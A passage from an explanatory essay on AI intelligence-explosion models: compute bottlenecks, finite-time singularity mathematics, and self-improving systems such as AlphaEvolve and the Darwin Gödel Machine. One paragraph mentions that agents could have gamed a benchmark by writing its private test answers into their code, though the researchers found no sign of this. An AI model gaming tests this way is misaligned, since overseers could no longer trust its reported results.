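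To find out which case applies, they studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared the cost of staff relative to chips with the amount of research computing per employee to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies increase computing per employee when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing. Labour and computing are good substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, while an elasticity of 0 means companies need them in fixed proportions.

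The first estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion. Computing became much cheaper compared with wages, and companies bought far more of it for each employee. But their largest models were also growing, so an experiment close to the size of those models became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of this size instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would rule out an explosion unless ideas were getting easier to find.

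The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The paper also had no direct figures for research computing, so it assumes that this was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and the paper says the lower estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

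Ho and Whitfill consider a case between the two. They estimate that computing makes up about two thirds of research spending at AI companies. If this share measures computing's importance to research, and labour can partly replace computing, then AI labour counts for only one third of research effort when the number of chips is fixed, so every estimated return must be divided by three. Their figure for language models, which Tadepalli gives as 1.89, falls to about 0.6. An explosion would need an original return above 3, and most estimates for particular kinds of software are below that.

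Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around the shortage of computing power, because better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful, so the number of experiments at that scale doesn't change. This is a good reply if researchers need experiments at the scale of the best current models, but it isn't known whether they do.

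Researchers might also learn enough from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's model, experiments that needed a thousandth of the computing power would let researchers run a thousand times as many, but this gain would happen only once. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Eth and Davidson's other, more modest suggestions are that AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and work on methods that need little computing, such as prompting.

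Training may depend on scale in a similar way. In the pessimistic study that Tadepalli uses, algorithms became about 6,900 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 of that came from improvements that depend on larger amounts of computing. If most good algorithms are like this, progress could slow sharply on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may instead have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

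Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to settle such questions. A company could randomly assign its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover, or check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Testing this at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

Data could also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that an AI already superhuman at AI research could invent a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. This argument depends on the explosion being far along before the shortage becomes serious. The article still expects a data shortage to slow the process.

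### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam says the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but his figure implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 instead of their 0.6.

Such low values are quite plausible. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Putting those gains into the same calibration gives a loop strength between about 0.14 and 0.28. Using the higher gain at Anthropic, but applying it only to the third of research spending that goes on labour, gives about 0.2. However, each of these values would roughly double if algorithms improved tenfold a year. They are also averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Naam's range is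 a reasonable low estimate, but the data don't rule out a loop several times stronger.

Some of Naam's other arguments are less useful for deciding whether the returns are high enough. He points out that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources. Under Jones's equation, both are true whenever β is above 0, even if the return to research is 3 and automation would cause an explosion. Naam's argument that real-world research is harder than benchmarks is more relevant, because it suggests that each index point adds less to research than the test scores imply.

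Naam also argued in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Companies and outside evaluators have since published more direct measurements. He accepts that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he expects progress to be incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

The difference between his estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues matters even if both are right that the loop is below the threshold. At a strength of 0.6, each improvement people make leads to 2.5 improvements in total, counting the original, compared with 1.25 at a strength of 0.2. If its AI stopped helping with research, a laboratory would lose about three-fifths of its progress in the first case and about a fifth in the second.

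## Whether growth could become infinite in finite time

When better AI supplies all the researchers and the return to research is above 1, Jones's equation predicts that A will become infinite on a particular date. This is called a finite-time singularity, and it is a singularity in the literal sense.

Hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite in finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists "infinite progress" among nine meanings of "singularity" and notes that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complains that the word leads people to assume the whole idea depends on a mathematical infinity and dismiss it as unphysical. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity, but he works out what it would require because the same conditions determine how far a real acceleration could go.

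### Growth without delays

Suppose A starts at 1. If it grows at a speed of A per year, the result is ordinary exponential growth, and A reaches 2.7 after one year and about 22,000 after ten. If it grows at a speed of A² per year, then after t years

A = 1/(1 − t).

A is 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 of a year and 100 after 0.99 of a year, and it becomes infinite at the end of the year. The first doubling takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, and the infinite series of doubling times adds up to exactly one year.

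The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that merely raising the exponent from 1 to 2 had this effect. He then worked out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that any exponent above 1 is enough, although A takes longer to become infinite as the exponent gets closer to 1. If A initially grows at 100 per cent a year, it becomes infinite after five years with an exponent of 1.2, the earlier example for AI researchers, and after a hundred years with an exponent of 1.01.

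Ord gives a test for any growth law. If A grows at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite and f(A) stays above zero as A grows, A becomes infinite at time t*. When f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1. When f(A) = A, the integral is infinite, because each doubling takes the same amount of time and A would have to double infinitely many times.

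Some growth laws eventually exceed every exponential but never become infinite in finite time. In Ord's main example, A grows at a speed of A log A, using natural logarithms. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which rises as A rises. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. After ten years it has 6,631 digits but is still finite. The first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. Later ones keep getting shorter, but their total duration still grows without limit. A slightly faster law, A(log A)², does become infinite in finite time.

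Ord thinks the law A log A could describe real research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil suggested the same law for the same reason in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He wrote two books about the Singularity but didn't believe in a mathematical singularity. According to Ord, Kurzweil found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

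In these equations, this intermediate kind of growth requires a very particular law. Slightly stronger diminishing returns would make it slower than exponential. If the equations described AI research well, almost any growth faster than exponential would become infinite in finite time.

### When feedback takes time

The equations assume that each improvement affects research immediately. In real feedback, each cycle takes time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl grows in steps of that length. In AI research, the steps can last for months or years.

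Suppose that each system builds a successor that is better by A², and that each cycle takes six months. Since 1 + 1² = 2 and 2 + 2² = 6, A goes

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, ...

A grows very fast, but only a finite number of cycles have finished by any given date, and each has added a finite amount, so A is finite on every date. This is still true if a faster-growing function replaces A², or if the cycles get shorter, as long as they never become shorter than some fixed minimum, even one second.

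Shorter cycles bring the result closer to the smooth curve. With ten steps a year, each adding a tenth of A², A is only 6.1 at the end of the first year, when the smooth curve becomes infinite. Six months later, A is above 16,000.

Ord's conclusion also holds in a smooth model, which is closer to how a laboratory works, with many projects running at once. If today's speed of growth depends on what A was six months ago, growth can be faster than any exponential, but A can't become infinite in finite time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that delay becomes a limit as research speeds up.

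An infinity therefore requires cycles that keep getting shorter, with no minimum. For cycles of changing length, Ord proves that A becomes infinite by a fixed date if and only if

- the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from all the cycles add up to infinity.

He calls the condition on cycle lengths the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time. Larger gains than required don't make up for cycles that shrink too slowly.

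For example, suppose the first cycle takes a month, the second half a month, the third a third of a month, and so on. The total time grows without limit as cycles are added, so there would be no singularity even if each cycle multiplied A by 2 to the power of A, which soon produces numbers too long to write down.

If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 months rather than 1/n, and adds only 1/n to A, the cycle lengths add up to about 101 months, so A becomes infinite after a little over eight years. Yet ten months before the end, after about 10^100 cycles, A has risen by only 231. For nearly all of its history, a process with a true mathematical singularity can be much less dramatic than one whose growth stays finite, so whether a model contains a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous the process would be.

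Ord also warns against using doubling time, which is easier to observe, in place of generation time. In the series 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, each cycle takes six months, but the doubling time falls from six months to about five weeks over the first four cycles. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but A never becomes infinite.

### Solomonoff's four years

The earliest model of this kind came from Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting at which AI research began. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point speed is infinite. Yudkowsky put the beginning of this argument to Kurzweil, but only to question whether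 the old trend would continue.

The original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), also includes a fixed annual budget for computers that do the work of computer scientists. When only the human community is working on it, the cost of computing halves every four years, and it falls faster as the artificial community grows. If a year's budget could at first buy the equivalent of the whole human community, growth becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21 and a half. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

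Moravec showed that the machines don't need to double in speed with each generation. According to Ord, he found that the infinity survives if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. The table compares these cases, and adds one in which the doublings continue but no cycle can take less than a month:

| Speed of successive generations | Length of cycles, in years | Time for 10 cycles | Time for infinitely many |
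| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, ... | 4.00 years | 4 years |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, ... | 2, 0.5, 0.22, 0.13, ... | 3.10 years | 3.29 years |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, ... | 5.86 years | Unlimited |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., with a one-month minimum | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.08, 0.08, ... | 4.29 years | Unlimited |

After ten cycles, the process that leads to infinity is only about three and a half months ahead of the same process with a minimum cycle length of one month. An observer would have trouble telling them apart during the first four years.

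In practice, some minimum doubling time seems certain. The eleventh doubling in Solomonoff's series would take 17 hours, during which the AI would have to design, manufacture and install faster chips. The simple version also ignores the rising cost of chip progress.

Solomonoff, like his successors, did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that "when infinities like this one occur in science, they indicate a breakdown" of the equations. He predicted from the 11-year case that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold. He compared the effect to encountering relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers within a single year.

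### Infinities that come from the measure

Some quantities can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system works on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each hour of work, and that its developers reduce this by a tenth of a percentage point every month:

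| Month | Hours completed without failure | Average hours between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 100 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 200 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column has the same shape as the curve for A² and becomes infinite in month 10. The middle column rises by a tenth of a point a month until it reaches 100 per cent, or perfect reliability, which is hard to achieve but not paradoxical.

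Physicists met a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing escapes, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates. The description also contains an infinity at the centre, which remains whatever coordinates are used.

METR's time horizon resembles the time between failures. It has grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, and extending a trend that curves upward steeply enough would give a date on which it becomes infinite. As Ord points out, an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tasks, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning on the job or at original work, and another system might do the same tasks with far less computing power or solve much harder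 ones.

An infinite horizon may not require perfect reliability, because METR's usual figure is based on a success rate of only 50 per cent. An AI that succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

Time horizons measure duration, not speed. An AI that can work for a year without a mistake doesn't necessarily finish building its successor any sooner, so Ord doubts that a rising horizon would shorten the generation time as a real singularity requires.

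The choice of scale matters less here than it does for claims of acceleration, because if A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does log A. It matters only when one measure can grow to infinity while another stays bounded. For example, the time between failures can grow without limit, while accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. Computational efficiency may be another measure that can grow while others stay bounded, since unlimited efficiency would solve a great many problems but might not help with work that nobody knows how to score.

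### Where the acceleration would stop

Besides a minimum generation time, there may be a ceiling on ability itself. Ord separates several ceilings that people tend to treat as one. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't predict a chaotic system far ahead. The solar system has only one star to supply energy. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm, and the training data may lack information that an AI needs. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these ceilings, or earlier. Ord therefore criticises the habit of assuming that the result would be close to all-knowing.

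The physical limits on growth are very high. Sandberg estimates that a one-kilogram object about a metre across could hold at most about 10^43 bits, which is roughly a hundred doublings above a one-terabyte drive. Solomonoff's series becomes implausible after about ten doublings, when the next one has to happen within a day. If that comparison is any guide, the time each cycle takes will end the acceleration long before growth reaches its physical limits.

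Ord expects generation times to have a minimum because the fast loops achieve so little by themselves. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but if the model itself doesn't change, it will soon run out of useful changes to make to the scaffold. Further progress then depends on the slower loops, and the slowest, designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines, could take decades.

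He describes a plausible explosion in phases. At first people do all the research, and ability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, research cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, the growth rate stops rising and progress is exponential again, but faster than when people did the research. Eventually ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

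Suppose each cycle doubles ability, the first takes a year, and each later one is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. The lengths add up to ten years, so without a minimum cycle length, ability would become infinite at the end of the tenth year. If no cycle can take less than a month, the shortening stops after the 24th cycle, a little over nine years in, when ability is nearly 17 million times its starting level. Ability then doubles every month until it nears a ceiling. A model without the minimum would match this growth exactly for the first nine years and diverge from it during the tenth.

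(This assumes that each cycle improves ability by the same percentage. If each cycle instead added the same fixed amount, growth after the 24th cycle would follow a straight line.)

### What rising growth rates can't prove

A rising growth rate does not by itself mean that A will become infinite in finite time, although it does in the simple equations, where the rate rises along with A. Ord gives the example of a laboratory that reports its AI improving by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after that. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, A grows about 310-fold in the first year and about 81-million-fold in two, but it is finite on every date.

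A process that does lead to infinity can also be mistaken for ordinary growth until late. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) models people adding to knowledge at a steady pace while computers add more and more. If the human contribution alone would double computer speed every two years, computers are only 5 per cent faster than that trend predicts nearly nine years before the infinity, and 58 per cent faster nearly three years before it. Moravec thought the model's assumptions too optimistic.

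Ord argues more generally that elasticities like those Tadepalli and others estimate can't establish whether an explosion will happen. An elasticity above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is evidence against it. But whether A becomes infinite depends on the whole future relationship between ability and progress, and stronger growth in one range can make up for weak growth in another. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, since how far and how fast these can fall is better evidence.

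### What is left without the infinity

Some economists have rejected models outright for predicting an infinity. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper that allows only exponential growth of knowledge, on the grounds that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He replies that a model can be accurate for the present and the near future even if some factor it leaves out takes over before the infinity.

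The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years, the human population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. If this pattern had continued, the population would have become infinite on a fixed date. Growth fell below the trend around the 1970s, but until then Kremer's equation had described the long acceleration better than an exponential could.

Most uses of the word singularity therefore don't depend on growth becoming infinite. Good's explosion and Vinge's event don't require it, and neither does self-sustaining acceleration, which could occur while the cycles in Ord's phases were getting shorter. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that people commonly use the term for any rapid takeoff, although only hyperbolic growth, the kind that A² produces, has a real singularity. They expect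 friction to slow growth into an S-curve long before it could become infinite, and say that nobody knows at what point the slowdown will come.

Enormous change doesn't require a growth rate that keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms together multiply the effective computing power available for AI by about ten each year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For each AI running today, that would be enough to run more than one for every person on Earth. Ord similarly argues that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, even though the shape of the curve would be unchanged.

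## Whether a self-improving system improves in every domain

The growth equations describe AI by a single quantity, such as the efficiency of its algorithms. Real systems have many abilities, and a system could get much better at writing code without getting better at teaching or negotiating. Whether self-improvement spreads to every ability depends on which parts of itself a system can change and how it finds out whether a change has helped.

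### The Gödel machine

The most general design for a self-improving system is the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part interacts with the outside world using any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs about the whole program, including itself. The program's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, the known properties of its environment, and its utility function, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

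The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program and looks for a proof that making one of them now would bring more utility than leaving the program alone. If it finds a proof, the machine carries out that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, even the proof searcher.

This rule stops the machine from accepting the first small gain it finds, because leaving the program unchanged includes the option of searching for longer. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 5 per cent faster but rule out a 50 per cent gain that it would otherwise find an hour later. If the axioms are true, the machine can't prove that the small rewrite is better than waiting. A proven rewrite is also an improvement overall, because the utility function counts rewards from every kind of task. A change that helped with chess but did more damage elsewhere would fail.

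A Gödel machine can't always find the proofs it needs. The mathematician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites even if it has unlimited computing power, and a real one must also ignore any whose proof takes too long to find. People improve software without proofs every day by making a change and measuring the result, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

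A more serious problem in practice is that nobody can write down the axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that lets a coding agent run tests. The tool may confuse an agent whose language model is used to different tools, even though it seems certain to help. To prove that it helps, the machine would need axioms from which it could deduce how a huge neural network will behave on tasks it has not yet been given.

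### Testing instead of proving

In practice, self-improving systems have tested each change instead of proving that it helps. Testing is much easier than proof, but it shows only that a change helped with the tasks in the test.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs by trial and error. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). Gemini language models then propose edits, the evaluator scores the results, and a database keeps promising versions as material for further edits.

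This method works in many fields. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's own training. One important routine in that training multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to choose the tile size. The evaluator timed each candidate on real chips. Half of the matrix shapes in the data guided the search, and the other half tested whether the result worked on new shapes. The routine became 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The search took days, whereas such work had taken engineers months.

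This is a real but weak case of an AI improving its own training. The two percentages imply that the routine took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved roughly 5 per cent. If every round of improvement cut training time by 1 per cent and took three months, halving it would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback takes months to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve.

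The Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. It begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model, a tool for running commands and a simple editor. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. A separate model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests one improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, but weaker ones still have some chance.

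After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20 per cent at the start. It had given itself an editor that could change part of a file instead of replacing all of it. It had also begun to make several attempts at each task and use a model to choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions, both on SWE-bench and on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages:

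| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the changes, the agent doing the modifying never improved. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, although the gains soon tapered off. Letting the agents modify themselves added another 11 points, so ordinary search could produce most of the gain and only about a third depended on the feedback loop. Even that comparison may overstate the benefit of self-improvement, because a run of the full system took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-improvement cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether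 the system would have kept improving in a longer run.

Keeping an archive of earlier agents also mattered. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only its latest agent made almost no progress.

### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself by practising coding, because improving itself is a coding task. In other fields, the task and self-improvement require different skills. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at modifying its own code.

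Their solution puts the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into a single program, which they call a hyperagent, so that the system can edit both. They tried it on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, and on writing reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's performance during training.

The score for paper review rose from 0 to 0.71, but this overstates the improvement, because the first agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5. An existing hand-built reviewer scored 0.63, which is within the margin of error of the new result.

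The robot experiment was a better test of generality. During the search, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one for getting the robot's body as high as possible, which requires jumping. The score rose from 0.06 to 0.37, slightly above the 0.35 of a standard reward function. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0 on both tasks. When people rewrote its fixed instructions for each field, it did about as well as the hyperagents, with no statistically significant difference, which suggests that hyperagents replaced some human engineering.

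Zhang, Zhao and their colleagues took improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics, stopped them from changing further, and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original improver typically achieved nothing. The evolved ones produced much better graders, apparently because they had learned general habits such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts and tracking performance. This is evidence that skill at improving can carry over from one field to another, but Zhang and colleagues say their experiments don't establish that the improvement accelerates.

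Other successors change different parts of the process. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by estimating how productive their descendants will be. This estimate is closer to the reproduction number than an agent's own test score is, because it accounts for what an improvement leads to. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this research as moving from proof to testing, and then to systems that can edit their own procedure for making changes.

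### What general improvement requires

A system can't improve a part that it can't change, and all these systems leave important parts fixed:

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program, and some of its own prompts | The language models, the evaluator and the rest of the program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | The language model, the tests, the choice of parents and the step that suggests improvements |
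| Hyperagents (main experiments) | The agent's tools and way of working, and the procedure for proposing changes | The language model, the tests and the choice of parents |

The most important component that the Darwin Gödel Machine does not improve is its language model. On the full Polyglot test, where the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, the system raised its score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The simple starting agent scored 32 per cent when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so replacing the model raised the score slightly more than 80 rounds of self-modification did. AlphaEvolve does affect its underlying model, Gemini, but only by making its training slightly more efficient.

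A system also needs a reliable test, and designing one can be hard even in mathematics. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules it needed to find valid solutions. A test can also fail because a system learns to pass it without acquiring the skill. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so agents could have ended up with answers written into their code. The researchers inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of this.

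Even after passing a reliable test, an improvement may not help elsewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on this are mixed:

| Where the agent evolved | Where the researchers tried it | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
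| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The researchers interpret all of these results as signs of general improvement. This is reasonable for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench, which also did well with another model and on another test. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point with either Claude model, so its changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. All of the tests were of programming, so they don't show whether either agent improved in other domains.

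The last requirement is enough resources for experiments. Each new agent in the SWE-bench run cost only about $275 on average because the language model never changed. Zhang, Hu and their colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code, but they didn't try it because training a model takes so much computing power. If each candidate required a $10 million training run, 80 rounds would cost $800 million. The most important changes are therefore also the most expensive to test, unless small training runs predict the results of large ones.

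### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI research doesn't need every human ability, so a feedback loop could be strong in AI research while most other abilities improve slowly. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by dividing AI's capability into narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, and broad capability, which produces value in the rest of the economy. In their model, better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms therefore doesn't include broad capability.

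Broad capability also accelerates only if enough of the progress in algorithms carries over to it. Suppose the loop's total strength is 1.1, just above the threshold of 1. When algorithms improve by 1 per cent, their growth rate rises by 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that each such improvement also makes algorithms 0.2 per cent less effective at raising broad capability, perhaps because other fields lack training data. The growth rate of broad capability then falls by 0.1 per cent, so progress in other fields slows while AI research speeds up.

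The two kinds of capability overlap. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include most tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as software, games and much of mathematics. There could be breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields hardly changed. Self-sustaining acceleration might at first make little difference to people outside the accelerating fields.

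### Growth spurts

A narrow acceleration may also stall because AI can improve only some parts of AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which takes 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5. A 1 per cent improvement in the process makes training 0.5 per cent more efficient at the start, but only 0.09 per cent more efficient after the tenfold gain and 0.01 per cent after the hundredfold gain.

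Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The elasticities can be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration while the easy part still makes up much of the total, then fall as that part becomes negligible. This can happen soon, as with the matrix routine that AlphaEvolve sped up, which took only a twentieth of the training time to begin with.

Some parts also have little room to improve. A routine that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

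AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. A new model architecture is harder to check because it may do well in a small experiment and fail in a large one. If progress speeds up and then stalls, it can speed up again if AI learns to improve the part that was limiting it. One short acceleration therefore isn't good evidence that the next will be longer, or that there won't be another.

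### Domains without checkable answers

Novikov and colleagues describe the need for an automatic evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation. This requirement rules out tasks that need manual experiments and makes the method hard to apply to questions on which experts disagree, such as whether a novel is good or a company has the right strategy.

Human judgements can stand in for the missing answers, as they did in the paper-review experiment, where the correct answer was whatever the conference had decided. But an agent would lose a point on such a test for recognising that reviewers had wrongly rejected an excellent paper. A system can learn to match human judgement this way, but the test doesn't reward it for doing better.

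The best counterargument is that a superhuman AI researcher could invent better ways to learn. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while optimizing only its benchmark scores, might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. A system using that algorithm could learn a profession roughly as a new employee does. AI might also help design training exercises for fields that lack them.

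Part of this argument is strong, because researchers can measure how quickly a system learns by giving it unfamiliar tasks with clear answers, as the ARC games do. A narrow loop could therefore improve learning ability itself. The resulting system might then do well in fields where good feedback exists but is rare. A surgeon learns from hundreds of operations rather than millions, and a good enough learning algorithm might do the same.

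The argument is weaker where feedback is late or missing. Even the best learner can't find out this year whether a pension reform will work over thirty years. But people face the same difficulty, and AGI only has to match them. Late or missing feedback is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will become vastly superhuman at everything than to doubt that it will reach human level.

### Which threshold comes first

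If a narrow self-improvement loop is strong enough, self-sustaining acceleration could begin before AGI, in systems that still couldn't manage a shop or remember a client's preferences for a year. AGI might follow quickly if the loop produced a better way to learn, or much later if the acceleration proved temporary.

AGI could also arrive without a self-improvement loop. Companies might collect training data for one occupation after another, until their systems matched people in all of them. These systems could do AI research too, but diminishing returns or a shortage of chips might slow progress. Employment could then change completely without an intelligence explosion.

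The two thresholds could also be reached at about the same time if they depend on the same missing ability. Suppose AI can already run experiments but chooses the wrong ones because it doesn't learn enough from long experience. An invention that fixed this might complete the automation of AI research and also make AI good at most other jobs.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Experiments with self-improving agents give this some support, since the clearest gains came in programming, where results are easy to test. But AI research also takes good judgement about which ideas to pursue. If self-improvement can't sustain itself until AI has that judgement, the narrow threshold may require much of what AGI requires.

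### Forecasts of both

Jack Clark made the best-known forecast about automating AI research, putting the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at better than 60 per cent. He told Axios that people would be able to ask an AI to "make a better version of yourself", and that it would do so completely autonomously.

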